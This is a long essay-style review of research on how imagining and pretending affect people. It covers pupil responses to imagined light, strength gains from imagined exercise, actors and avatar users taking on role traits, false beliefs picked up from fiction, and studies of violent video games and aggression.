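Mental effort also widens the pupil, but it doesn't seem to explain the effect of imagined brightness. People didn't rate dark images as harder to form. More complicated shapes took more effort and widened the pupils, and brightness had a separate effect.

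Another 52 people imagined familiar scenes without being shown them first. Their pupils were smaller for a sunny sky than for a night sky, and smaller for their mother's face in sunlight than for the same face in shade. When the researchers asked 21 people about the purpose of the study, only two mentioned pupils, and neither mentioned light. In a separate test, people tried to enlarge or shrink their pupils on command, but the average size was 5.0 millimeters either way.

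This is a clearer case of contagion than Charles's flinch, because the screen stays the same and only the imagining changes. A person can't narrow her pupils directly, but she can do it indirectly by picturing the sun, and presumably she can end the effect by thinking of something else.

People with stronger, more vivid imagery also show larger responses, according to *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, and one person's response varies with how vivid her images are from moment to moment. People with aphantasia, as a group, showed no sign of the response. One explanation in the study is that vivid imagining sends signals to the midbrain circuits that control the pupil, which respond as if the signals had come from the eye. If so, the person knows she is imagining, but that information doesn't reach the circuits that control her pupils.

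The pupil also responds to more than light when people are looking at something. *New Light on the Mind's Eye* describes experiments that showed a bright image to one eye and a dark image to the other. Although the light stayed the same, the pupils narrowed whenever the person became aware of the bright image. Laeng and Sulutvedt suggest that the pupil adjusts in advance to the light the brain expects, which would protect the eye. Imagining may therefore affect the pupil through a system that already responds partly to expectation, which would make the effect less surprising.

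### Strength from imagined exercise

Gendler's motor cases concern imagined movement. *Kinesthetic imagery training of forceful muscle contractions increases brain signal* describes a study by Yue and Cole in which people trained a little-finger muscle for four weeks using only their imagination. Afterward, they could push the finger sideways with 22 percent more force. Ranganathan and colleagues later found strength gains in both finger and upper-arm muscles. *Motor effort training with low exercise intensity improves muscle strength* reports that these gains came with an increase in the brain signal that accompanies planning and carrying out a strong contraction.

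*Elderly may benefit more from motor imagery training in gaining muscle strength* pooled 25 studies of healthy adults and found that imagined training increased strength more than no exercise, with an effect size of 1.10, which is usually considered large. But people who have spent weeks rehearsing an effort may also try harder on the strength test than people who have done nothing, so real exercise is a tougher comparison.

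*Influence of motor imagery training on hip abductor muscle strength* compared imagined and real training of the muscles that move the leg out to the side. Strength improved after two weeks of imagined training but showed no apparent improvement after two weeks of real isometric exercise, in which a person pushes without moving. The researchers suspected that two weeks was too short for the real exercise to work, so the result doesn't establish that imagining an exercise is better than doing it. For skills, some experiments have found that mental and physical practice help about equally, while others have found that mental practice alone does nothing. Mental practice seems to work best when added to physical practice.

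In one experiment, two groups had a little finger immobilized in a splint for four weeks, and one group regularly imagined contracting it as hard as possible. The muscle shrank in both groups, but only the group that hadn't imagined contractions lost strength. Imagining them had apparently kept the nervous system in practice at driving the muscle.

Imagined exercise therefore gave the body only part of what real exercise provides. Imagining a contraction uses much of the brain circuitry that produces one, and that circuitry adapted while the muscle wasted from disuse. The pupil's response suggests a similar pattern, in which imagining something has real effects where it shares a mechanism with actually seeing or doing it. Someone who does imaginary finger exercises knows that her finger hasn't moved, and like Velleman's smoker, she is glad of the result.

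### How the brain tells imagined from seen

If imagining and seeing share so much machinery, why do people so rarely confuse them? Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, consider two explanations. The brain might keep track of the intention to imagine and discount the resulting signals. Or it might judge by signal strength, since imagined signals are usually weaker than those from the eyes.

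It is hard to decide between these possibilities with an ordinary experiment, because people soon learn that real images sometimes appear, and this changes their answers. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore gave each participant a single trial. They combined the answers with brain imaging and a mathematical model, and concluded that the brain mixes imagined and seen signals, then judges something to be real if the combined signal crosses a threshold.

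Suppose a woman is watching a noisy screen for faint stripes, and she takes them to be real when the signal passes a threshold of 10. Imagining stripes usually gives her a signal of 6, so she knows she is only imagining them. If faint stripes then appear and add 5, the total is 11 and she correctly reports seeing stripes, though more than half of the signal came from her imagination. Another time, the screen shows only noise, but she imagines stripes unusually vividly and the noise happens to look a little like them. The total again passes 10, and she sees stripes that aren't there.

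People can also mistake something real for something imagined. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts an experiment in which C. W. Perky had people describe objects they were imagining while she projected dim pictures of such objects in front of them. They took the pictures for their own imagination. On the threshold account, the pictures were too faint to count as real. With a lower threshold, people would have recognized the pictures as real, but they would also have mistaken more imagined images for real ones. Any fixed threshold will produce some errors of both kinds, but they will be uncommon as long as most of what we see is much stronger than most of what we imagine.

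Studies disagree about whether imagining something helps people detect it. Some have found that it does, as we would expect if imagining simply added to what people see. Others, including one by Segal and Fusella, found that imagining made people less able to detect faint images. These findings may be compatible. Someone who imagines stripes may say "yes" more often both when the stripes are there and when they aren't. She would then catch more real stripes but be worse at telling the two cases apart.

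Strength, in the sense of vividness, also can't be the only clue to whether something is imagined or seen. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper on how images help and hinder seeing, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible things, and that they can often move an image at will, which they can't do with a real object. The paper therefore uses "strength" for a mixture that includes plausibility and control as well as vividness. This makes the account more believable but harder to test, because almost anything that helps people tell imagining from seeing could then count as part of strength.

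The brain could avoid confusing imagination with reality if people never imagined sensory detail, but that detail is sometimes useful. If people imagined only shapes and positions, the brain could treat anything with color and texture as real. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* gives an example where shapes and positions would be enough: working out whether a couch will fit through a door, for which its color doesn't matter. But someone who got food poisoning may do well to avoid other dishes that look or taste like the one that made her ill, and to do that she needs to remember more than the dish's general category.

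People seem to have little insight into these mistakes. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked people how confident they were in what they had seen, and the ratings did not distinguish imagined images from real ones. But a person can also know that something is unreal while it still looks real. In a lucid dream, for instance, the dreamer sees a street around her and knows that she is asleep.

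The threshold concerns only whether something looks real, so it can't explain why the shark story made people sweat. No reader was reported to have thought they were seeing a shark in the laboratory. Their mental images must have been well below the threshold, yet they still caused sweating, just as imagining the sun can narrow the pupils of someone who knows she is looking at a gray screen. The threshold may matter more for a child in her bedroom at night, who can barely see the coat on the door and may mistake it for the monster she has been imagining.

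## Actors and players who keep part of the role

Imagining contractions of a finger muscle over four weeks can strengthen the finger. Actors may spend longer than that imagining that they are someone else, and they also speak and move as that person. *The Impact of Acting on Student Actors* (1999), by Suzanne Burgoyne, Karen Poulin and Ashley Rearden, drew on interviews with theater students. One student, Allen, had played a character with a distinctive walk, and he caught himself walking that way around campus, with the character's bad attitude toward everything he saw. He remembered thinking, "Whoa, I don't know if this has gone too far or not."

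Theater researchers call this boundary blurring. Arias (2019), in *In the Wings*, a thesis on actors' mental health, notes that an actor may bring her own life into the part or take some of the part home. Only the second is leakage. It can be welcome, as when Arias played a confident, resilient young woman and found herself becoming more like her. Isaac Butler, who later wrote a history of Method acting, the approach in which actors try to feel what their characters feel, had a worse experience as a student. He hated the person he became during rehearsals, and after performances he stared at the wall of his dorm room for hours, trying to get back to normal.

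Interviews like these are good evidence that boundary blurring happens and of what it is like. Allen's walk is especially convincing because it was specific to the role. His bad attitude is less convincing, since many students have one without being in a play. But interviews can't show how common the experience is, particularly when researchers look for people who have had it. *Dramatic actors and the nature of role taking experiences* (1993) describes ten actors chosen because a role had affected them. Brown (2019) interviewed six screen actors about blurred lines between their roles and their lives.

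It is also hard to tell what caused a change. Burgoyne and her colleagues linked students' distress to dark, violent or sexual plays, but also to pressure from directors and to the acting techniques they imposed. A student playing a bully may snap at her roommate because of the role, or because her director kept her in rehearsal until midnight. And if directors cast surly students in surly parts, an actor may notice a trait she has always had and blame the play.

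Actors may also miss changes that other people see. ArtsHub's *Out of character* reports an acting teacher's account of a gentle, polite student who became rude and aggressive while he was playing a particular role. The account doesn't depend on the student's memory, but the teacher knew what the role was and may have been looking for signs of it. Roommates who hadn't seen the play could provide better evidence by rating the actor's manner before casting, during the run and a month after it closed.

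### Actors before and after a monologue

In *Rating the Acting Moment*, Panero and Winner (2021) avoided some of these problems by testing 44 acting students and 43 other students on the spot. Everyone performed the same monologue for a camera after at most half an hour of preparation. Before preparing and right after performing, they filled in a questionnaire on dissociation, a disruption in a person's usual sense of self, time or surroundings. In one item, they reported whether they had felt as if they were floating above the scene and watching themselves.

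On a scale from 1 to 5, the acting students' average score rose from 1.92 to 2.08, and the other students' rose from 1.82 to 1.98. Only the acting students' increase was statistically significant. Panero and Winner suggest that actors dissociate more than other people when they step into a role, though they warn against reading much into so small an effect. But both averages rose by 0.16 points, so there is little reason to think from these scores that the groups reacted differently.

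Pretending may not have caused the increase. Performing for a camera makes people nervous, and nerves can also make time seem to slow down. A comparison group who read a weather report to the same camera would help separate the effects of pretending from those of nerves. The questionnaire also measured how detached students felt from themselves, not whether they picked up the character's traits, so we can't tell from it whether many students are like Allen.

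Earlier surveys had more alarming results, with student actors scoring above the usual cut-off for a dissociative disorder. These surveys asked the students to recall their experiences, and some items describe what acting classes encourage, such as becoming so involved in a fantasy that it feels real. An actor might agree with that item because she is proud of being able to do it.

### Why part of a role persists

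Butler's bleak evenings are an example of immediate contagion. Allen's walk came back after he had left the stage, so it looks more like delayed contagion. Fisher thinks the two kinds need different explanations.

Fisher explains immediate contagion by how closely imagining a state can resemble being in it. Someone who merely imagines a venomous spider on her back doesn't try to brush it off. She can easily stop imagining it because it has so little influence on what she does. But an actor's imagined attitudes guide her real movements. To perform a timid shuffle convincingly, she may have to take on timidity in a way that is hard to distinguish from being timid. Fisher argues that this is harder to give up when the play ends because it is much more like an ordinary state of mind.

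The same should be true of people who play a character in a video game or in virtual reality, since they also act on what they imagine. If so, playing a villain should tend to affect people more than watching one. But nobody has an independent measure of how closely a role resembles the real thing, so any role that leaks will seem in hindsight to have resembled it closely. A researcher could start by comparing actors who rehearse a quarrel at full intensity with actors who only walk through the same lines and moves.

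Allen's case clearly illustrates habit, Fisher's explanation for delayed contagion. He practiced the walk in rehearsal until he no longer had to think about it, much as other people check for their keys on the way out. According to Arias, Geer wrote in a 1993 essay on actors' "emotional hangovers" that applause and a director's praise reward an actor for behaving like the character.

Habit explains the walk better than it explains the attitude. Crossing a campus is a lot like crossing a stage, so it could easily trigger a practiced walk, but it is less clear what would trigger a practiced contempt for everything in sight. Fisher replies, in effect, that people also form mental habits, including the habit of taking a character's perspective. If he is right, an understudy who rehearses for weeks but never performs should be nearly as prone to delayed contagion as the lead, apart from any effect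 of applause.

### Whether an immersed actor believes the role

The likeness that Fisher describes should be greatest in immersion, when a person is so absorbed in a pretense that she stops noticing she is imagining. *The Imagination Box* (Liao and Doggett, 2014) begins with Jim Carrey, who played the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*. According to Kaufman's friend Bob Zmuda, Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of filming and spent the rest as Kaufman or Tony Clifton, one of Kaufman's alter egos. Afterward Carrey had trouble dropping the Clifton role and would wake up as him.

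In *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, Susanna Schellenberg (2013) argues that people immersed in a fiction have moved part of the way toward belief. Someone immersed in imagining that she is a talented wizard may start to take it to be true, and her state then loses some features of imagining and gains some features of belief. Schellenberg compares this to the shades between yellow and red, where we can easily tell the clear cases apart but may be unable to classify a shade in the middle. On her view, a good actor can move quickly back and forth along this continuum.

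Her account would explain how people slip into immersion without noticing, since each step is so much like the last. It would also explain why it is hard to say whether Carrey believed he was Kaufman.

Liao and Doggett reject both arguments. They imagine a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers. At first she just goes through the motions, believing that she is a mother pretending to be a cop. She gradually becomes absorbed in the game, until she imagines that she is a cop. Both the content of her thought and her attitude toward it have changed. She never believed that she was a cop, so a scale from imagining something to believing that same thing doesn't describe this change.

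They also look at what immersed people do. Jim Carrey kept track of the cameras while playing Andy Kaufman, although his character was not making a film. Daniel Day-Lewis stayed in character as the paralyzed Christy Brown while making *My Left Foot* and insisted that people move him around the set, but he did not demand help in the bathroom. In a study by Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten, an adult having a pretend picnic with young children bit into a Playdough cookie. The children had been engrossed in the game, but the bite shocked them, and one asked whether she always ate Playdough. If they had half-believed it was a cookie, the bite should have surprised them less.

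Schellenberg partly answers this by allowing that a child who is immersed in being a crocodile, and is using her arms as the jaws, still believes that they are arms even though she isn't thinking about it. Similar background beliefs could explain the children's shock and Carrey's attention to the cameras. But if these beliefs explain everything an immersed person does, a state halfway to belief has little left to explain.

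Liao and Doggett add that a shade between yellow and red doesn't become easier to classify when we look back on it, whereas Carrey can probably now say easily that he was imagining. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and Carrey would have reasons to say he was imagining even if his state at the time had been less clear. They suggest that immersion has more to do with attention. The mother knows perfectly well that she isn't a cop, but she is paying attention to the game rather than to that fact.

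How much leakage immersion involves depends on which account is right. On Schellenberg's account, immersion is already a partial failure of quarantine, because the actor's beliefs have begun to change. Liao and Doggett think her beliefs are intact and she can use them as soon as something reminds her to. An interruption might help show which account is right. If an actor can say who she is the moment the director calls "cut", her beliefs were probably intact and she had just been attending to something else.

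An actor who gives his character's name when asked his name is harder to interpret. Liao and Doggett point out that he may take the question as part of the pretense, in which case his answer is correct. They also note that people tend to be annoyed with a Method actor who won't drop his role, whereas they would pity him if they thought he had lost touch with reality.

Neither account explains why Carrey woke up as Clifton after filming ended, though Fisher's appeal to habit might. During the shoot his leakage seems to have been the tolerated kind, since he did his job and hit his marks. It is less clear whether that was still true afterward, because Zmuda says Carrey had trouble stopping. Zmuda's account is not the most reliable evidence, though, since it is a friend's story about a film star's devotion to his craft.

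### What keeps most of a role out

Few actors who play murderers come to want to murder anyone. Fisher's first explanation is imaginative resistance, the difficulty people have in adopting a morally repugnant outlook even in imagination. Walton's well-known example is a story whose narrator says that a woman was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers who readily accept that a story has a dragon in it resist accepting that the killing was right.

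Fisher is interested in what people can't imagine about themselves. A video game player can imagine that his character wants to shoot innocent civilians but may be unable to imagine wanting to do so himself. When the character does something wildly against the player's wishes, the player tends to disown it. An attitude he never takes on, even in imagination, can't leak into his own feelings or actions.

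People don't resist imagining that they are braver or kinder than they are, so this barrier doesn't stop good traits from carrying over. But it is weakest where it would be most useful. Fisher acknowledges that people who already hold vile attitudes won't resist imagining them, and that resistance may fail when a player closely identifies with a character who resembles him. Some jobs also require people to overcome it. A detective may have to think like the killer she is chasing, and an actor who plays a killer has to do so at every performance.

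Fisher's second explanation is active quarantine, the deliberate effort to keep a role separate. A person can disavow the character's attitudes while playing, or give up the role afterward, as drama therapists' patients do in what is known as de-roling. Players of live-action role-playing games, for instance, may make a small ritual of taking off their costumes. Arias recommends that actors borrow de-roling exercises from drama therapy. She found only one acting technique, Alba Emoting, that explicitly aims to help actors get out of a role.

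*Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper on the personas that sex workers adopt at work, also reviews research on actors. It describes a consensus that actors' distress and fatigue come from failing to disengage from the character, not from acting itself, and it presents de-roling as a way to prevent them. That is plausible, but distress might also make it harder to disengage, so the connection alone doesn't show that de-roling would help.

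A fair test would randomly assign half the actors in several productions to ten minutes of de-roling after each performance. The other half would spend the ten minutes chatting, because any break might improve their mood. If Fisher is right that delayed contagion comes from habit, de-roling may improve an actor's mood that evening more than it helps her drop a walk she has practiced for six weeks.

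Panero and Winner's results suggest that actors may not need to lose themselves in a role to convince an audience. Two raters, who didn't know which students had trained as actors, judged how convincing the students' monologues were. The ratings were unrelated to how much the students dissociated, how absorbed they were or how empathetic they said they were. Among the acting students, only acting experience predicted a better performance. The monologues lasted only three minutes, however, so the finding may not hold for a full-length role.

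### Players who take on an avatar's traits

Experiments with avatars, the bodies that people control in virtual worlds, avoid the casting problem because researchers can assign roles at random. In 2007, Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave 32 students either an attractive or an unattractive avatar in virtual reality and let them see it in a virtual mirror. The students then met a stranger. Those with attractive avatars stopped about 1 meter away on average, compared with about 1.7 meters for the others, and told the stranger more about themselves. The stranger couldn't see whether a student's avatar was attractive, so better treatment of attractive avatars can't explain the difference.

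In a second experiment, 50 students negotiated how to split sums of money. Those with short avatars were about twice as likely as those with tall ones to accept an unfair offer. Yee and Bailenson named this tendency to behave like one's avatar the Proteus effect, after the Greek god who could change shape.

These students were still in virtual reality, so they may have been playing along with their assigned bodies. Behavior that continued after they took off the headset would be clearer evidence of leakage. Yee, Bailenson and Nicolas Ducheneaut tested for this in 2009 by having people negotiate face to face after leaving virtual reality. People who had just had a taller avatar still bargained harder.

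Ratan, Beyea and colleagues (2019), in *Avatar characteristics induce users’ behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes*, pooled 46 experiments that assigned avatars at random. The average correlation between the avatar's characteristics and people's behavior or attitudes was between 0.22 and 0.26, depending on which studies they included. The avatar therefore accounted for roughly 5 to 7 percent of the differences between people, which is larger than many effects of media. In a later meta-analysis, David Beyea, Ratan and others found stronger effects in virtual reality, as we would expect if immersion matters.

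There are two main explanations for why avatars change their users' behavior. People may look at their avatar and infer what they themselves are like, as someone in a good suit may feel more important. Or the sight of a tall figure may remind them of confidence. Yee and Bailenson found that people who controlled an avatar changed their behavior more than people who only watched a recording of it, so seeing the figure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

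In *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*, Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025) had people hold weights in virtual reality. Athletic avatars lowered participants' heart rates, but only if they had customized the avatars themselves.

Some of these effects depend on stereotypes that the players might reject if asked. In an experiment by Konstantina Kilteni and colleagues, people playing a drum in virtual reality moved more when their avatar was dark-skinned and casually dressed than when it wore a formal suit. They probably hadn't concluded that skin color affects how a person ought to drum, so this looks like contagion rather than export.

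Researchers know much less about how long the effect lasts. *The Proteus Effect* (Jacquemin, Gräf and Shayan, 2025) calls for research on the effect's long-term consequences. Angelica Ortiz de Gortari and colleagues have collected reports from video game players who kept some of a game's impulses and expectations after they stopped playing. Like the interviews with actors, these reports show that this happens, but not how often.

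### Simulating another person

Imagining another person's point of view may affect how people see themselves, even without an avatar or a stage. Meghan Meyer, Zidong Zhao and Diana Tamir tested this in *Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (2019), a series of experiments with more than 500 participants. People rated themselves on traits such as confidence, then rated someone else, such as a friend, then rated themselves again. Their second self-ratings were closer to the ratings they had given the other person. A woman who considered herself very confident, for example, would rate herself a little lower after thinking about a less confident friend. Something similar happened when participants thought about how another person would have experienced an event the participants remembered.

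Part of this could be anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have just used. But the self-ratings still differed a day later, when the earlier numbers should have had less influence. Thinking about a friend can also teach a person something about the scale. If the woman realizes that her friend is as confident as most people, she may sensibly conclude that she had been using the scale too generously and change her answer, even though her confidence hasn't changed.

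Fisher describes an experiment in which people saw a photograph of a professor and wrote about a day in his life. Those who wrote from the professor's perspective later rated themselves more analytical and intelligent than those who wrote about him objectively did. Imagining a professor's day is not a good reason to think oneself cleverer, so Fisher counts the effect as contagion.

Saying something one doesn't believe can have a similar effect. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King asked students to improvise a talk in favor of a view they didn't hold. The speakers generally moved closer to the view than students who only listened. David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication in 2024, in which nearly 4,900 people at 39 laboratories wrote essays. Those who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote on a neutral subject. This is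 some of the firmest evidence that playing a part can change a person's attitudes. But a person who has to defend a view may convince herself with her own arguments, in which case she has exported the attitude.

### Slow walkers and clever professors

Gendler's social examples of contagion relied mostly on priming, and the best known is Bargh's experiment with words about old age. He and his colleagues ran it twice in 1996, with only 30 students each time. Students who had seen those words took about 8.3 seconds to walk down a corridor, and the others took 7.3.

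Doyen and his colleagues found no such effect in 120 people. They then recruited ten experimenters to test 50 more, and led half of them to expect that the words about old age would slow people down and half to expect the opposite. People walked more slowly after the words only if their experimenter expected them to, possibly because the experimenters' behavior revealed what they expected. In any case, nobody had asked the students to imagine being old, so even a reliable result would have been little evidence about imagination.

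In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg asked people to imagine a typical professor for a few minutes and list what such a person is like. These people then answered about 13 percentage points more general-knowledge questions correctly than people who had done the same for soccer hooligans, or roughly four more questions in a quiz of 30.

Michael O'Donnell and a large group of colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 as a registered replication, with the method and analysis settled before they collected data. The original researchers had already tried the procedure again before this replication and found a difference of only 2 to 3 points. In the 23 laboratories that met all the requirements, with 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14 points, or about a twenty-fifth of one question.

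There is still some evidence that priming works. In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies that exposed people to words connected with an action or a goal, and found a small average effect on behavior. But they tested whether such words can nudge people toward a particular action, whereas Gendler needed evidence that thinking about a kind of person makes people behave like that kind of person. The two best-known results that seemed to show this have not held up.

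It may matter that quiz scores are hard to influence. Imagining a professor can easily lead someone to describe herself as cleverer, but it can't teach her the capital of Mongolia. Fisher also reports that people who had taken a professor's perspective did better on an analytic task than people who had taken a cheerleader's. Given the failure of the quiz result, this one needs a large replication before anyone relies on it. The changes in self-ratings are more believable, partly because describing yourself differently is a smaller change than performing better.

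Gendler could still cite the avatar experiments. People in them acted through another body, which is closer to what Allen did than to unscrambling sentences about bingo. But most of these studies have been small, and pooling small studies doesn't remove the bias that arises if researchers mainly publish the ones that found an effect. In a stronger test, dozens of laboratories would agree on a method in advance, as in the professor replication, and measure behavior after the headset comes off and again a week later.

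## False facts from stories and aggression after violent games

Unlike actors and people with avatars, readers don't play a part themselves, but they can still come to believe something false because a character in a story said it. In 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice tested this with a short story called *The Kidnapping*, which Appel and Richter later adapted for *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007). In the story, a radical political group appears to kidnap a student named Brad, but his parents and friends have staged it with the help of an actor. The characters also discuss unrelated matters, such as whether brushing your teeth is good for your gums, and half of the claims they make are false.

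People who had read a false claim in a story took longer to judge whether a related statement was true. A slow answer doesn't prove that someone believes the claim, so in 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis asked readers how much they agreed with such claims. Those who had read that sunlight is good for your skin, or that most forms of mental illness are contagious, were more inclined to agree. This happened only when the story was set at a university other than the reader's own, perhaps because people read more critically about a place they know.

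Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, repeated the experiment three times. Readers again became more accepting of the characters' claims, but a familiar setting did not consistently protect them from this effect.

Other researchers have used a general-knowledge quiz instead of asking people how much they agree with a statement. People who have read a story in which St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia sometimes give that answer later, though they repeat errors about obscure facts more often.

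Learning from fiction is often sensible. A reader who learns the layout of Edinburgh from a detective novel has good reason to trust it, since novelists usually get such things right. If she believes it for that reason, she has exported it. Belief in the claims in *The Kidnapping* is harder to explain this way, because they came with little support and many contradicted what most adults know. A reader who stopped to judge them would probably have rejected them, so believing them looks more like contagion.

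Quarantine still partly holds. Presumably nobody finished the story thinking Brad existed, and Liao and Gendler point out that people don't start believing in dragons after reading fantasy. The stories in these experiments were realistic, and the claims were factual rather than moral. Readers seem to separate a story's events from the real world more reliably than they separate general statements that could be true in both.

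### Why readers accept what characters say

One explanation, from Gilbert's theory, is that people believe what they read by default and need a second step to reject it. A reader who wants to know what happens next in a story may never take that step.

The other explanation is that absorbed readers are less critical. In 2000, the psychologists Green and Brock argued that a reader whose attention, imagery and feelings are all focused on a story loses access to some of what she knows about the real world. She may not notice that someone has entered the room, or that a character's claim contradicts something she knows.

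In a study by Green that Liao and Gendler describe, people read a story about a gay man who encounters homophobia at his old fraternity's reunion. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed that people in fraternities are homophobic, even after Green controlled for their earlier attitudes and experiences. But this is a correlation, and people may become more absorbed in a story because they find it believable.

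The two explanations are compatible. Belief by default would explain how a reader comes to accept a false claim, and absorption would explain why she doesn't reject it. But the evidence that absorption matters is weaker than one might expect. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that absorption could instead make readers less likely to repeat false claims. A reader who is following how events fit together may pay too little attention to a stray remark about toothbrushing to remember the error and repeat it.

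*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures. Absorption explained only a small part of the stories' greater influence immediately afterward, and no detectable part of it later.

Knowing that a story is fiction does little to stop it from influencing people. In one experiment, the same text influenced people as much when they thought it was a television drama script as when they thought it was a news transcript. Belief by default would help explain this. If people accept a statement as they understand it, a fiction label can help only if it prompts them to go back and check.

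Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017) argue that such beliefs are a problem for philosophers who define belief as a state that aims at truth. A reader knows novelists are free to make things up, but she accepts some of what they write without checking it. A defender of the definition could reply that these states are too weak to count as beliefs, but this is less convincing because they don't disappear soon after the reader closes the book.

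### Whether warnings help

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, first warned students that the stories might contain errors, but the warning did not reduce how much the students relied on them. In a second experiment, they warned everyone and used some stories written for sixth graders and others written for twelfth graders. The easier stories should have left readers more attention for spotting errors, but readers were just as likely to repeat the errors in them.

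In the third experiment, students had to press a key whenever they noticed an error. This reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Students later repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed while reading, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the research for the blog OnFiction.

These results suggest that readers can check what they read but usually don't. The preschoolers who knew monsters weren't real, but didn't think to comfort themselves with that knowledge, had a similar problem. A reader given a general warning knows that something in the story is false, but she still has to find it, which means repeatedly interrupting the story.

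Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, found that highlighting phrases for readers to evaluate made the readers more likely to repeat the errors in them. The highlighting probably made the phrases easier to remember without making readers any more likely to check them.

Warnings against a particular conclusion seem to work better. Liao and Gendler describe a study in which films that showed smoking favorably made young people more inclined to smoke, but not if an anti-smoking message came first. In another study, television had less effect on people's estimates of how common crime was if researchers had first prompted them to think about television's influence.

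In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) tested early school-aged children and found that only the older ones repeated false facts from stories they had heard. This is surprising, because younger children know less and are less sure what is real. The older children were also better at remembering that the facts came from a story, so they weren't confusing the story with something they had learned elsewhere. Like the older children who were more convinced by the Candy Witch's visits, they may have been easier to mislead because they learned more from what they were given.

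### Whether the effect grows with time

Appel and Richter had 81 people in Germany read either *The Kidnapping*, now set in Heidelberg, or an unrelated story. *The Kidnapping* came in two versions, each with eight true claims and eight false ones, and the claims that were true in one version were false in the other. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claims right after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

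Immediately after people read a false claim, their beliefs had shifted 0.34 points away from the truth on a 9-point scale, about 4 percent of its range. Two weeks later, the total shift was 0.61 points, or about 8 percent. Someone who was sure that exercise is good for the heart would probably still think so, but a little less firmly. True claims made no significant difference. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less swayed by the false claims than anyone else.

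Psychologists call an increase like this a sleeper effect. At first, a reader may discount what a character said because she remembers that it came from a story. If she later forgets the source but remembers the claim, she no longer has a reason to discount it. Fisher's appeal to habit wouldn't explain this delayed effect, because the reader hasn't practiced anything.

But the evidence that the effect grows is thin. Different people answered at each time, with only 29 readers of *The Kidnapping* in each group. The increase of 0.27 points for false claims is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Appel and Richter's test was significant because it compared false claims with true ones, and agreement with the true ones had risen slightly. They also reported that after two weeks readers were as certain of their answers as people who had read the other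 story, but the change in certainty over time wasn't significant.

Larger reviews suggest that the effects of stories last but don't generally grow. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 63 comparisons between people who had followed a story on radio, television or film and people who hadn't. The average effect was 0.268 standard deviations right afterward and 0.199 after more than a day. The difference wasn't significant, and the two figures come mostly from different studies. Almost all studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline.

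Oschatz and Marker found that stories kept their advantage over non-narrative messages for up to six months, but the advantage did not reliably increase. They found no clear advantage for beliefs, as opposed to attitudes and intentions, either immediately or later.

Neither review is an ideal test of the sleeper effect. Many of the stories came from health campaigns or other attempts to persuade, and viewers have little reason to discount a drama's accurate information about HIV. Viewers who accept it because it seems right are exporting it. The small German experiment tests leakage more directly, but someone would need to repeat it with several hundred people and remind half of them, just before the later test, where the claims came from.

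Effects also seem smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.322 in laboratory experiments and 0.112 in field experiments, and the field result was too imprecise to rule out no effect. People at home can talk over a film or ignore it, and they have many other distractions.

### Three studies of violent games

Games can affect beliefs too. In an experiment by Dmitri Williams that Liao and Gendler describe, people who encountered armed robbery in a video game came to think it more likely in the real world. The game didn't change how likely they thought physical assault, rape and murder were. Most of the public concern about violent games, however, is that they make players more aggressive.

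In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people aged 9 to 19. The studies measured how much they played violent games and, between three months and four years later, how physically aggressive they were. Physical aggression meant acts such as hitting someone or getting into a fight at school, as reported by the young people or by others who knew them.

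Those who played more violent games became somewhat more aggressive, even after the researchers accounted for earlier aggression. The coefficient was about 0.11, or 0.08 after adjusting for other differences such as sex. The 0.08 means that if two teenagers start out alike, but one is a standard deviation higher in violent play, we would expect that teenager's later aggression to be 0.08 standard deviations higher.

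Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson published another meta-analysis in 2020, covering 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They used the original studies' measures of aggression, mostly questionnaires, and found an average correlation of 0.059. In an exploratory analysis of the better-designed studies, the correlation was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link was weaker when more time had passed between the two measurements.

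To reduce the influence of researchers' expectations, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein fixed the hypotheses and analysis for their 2019 study before they saw the data. About 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds listed the games they had recently played, and the researchers used official ratings to judge how violent the games were. Parents or other carers answered questions about the teenagers' behavior, including whether they lost their temper, fought or bullied others. The study found no link between violent play and aggression.

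How the studies measure gaming and aggression may explain part of the disagreement. If a teenager reports both his games and his fights, he could exaggerate both to look tough, creating a link where none exists. Having a carer report his behavior avoids this problem, but she may not know about a fight on the school bus. Scales that include lying or a bad temper also measure something broader than physical aggression. None of these studies was designed to measure serious violent crime, which people often have in mind when they argue about games.

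### What a correlation of 0.059 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Drummond and colleagues' average correlation of 0.059 squares to about 0.0035, so differences in how much teenagers played violent games would account for about 0.35 percent of the variation in their aggression. The rest would come from other things, including measurement error.

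If we divided teenagers into two equal groups by how much they play violent games, a correlation of 0.059 would mean that about 52 percent of the heavier players were above average in aggression, compared with 48 percent of the lighter players. A parent who knew only which games her son played could barely predict whether he would get into fights.

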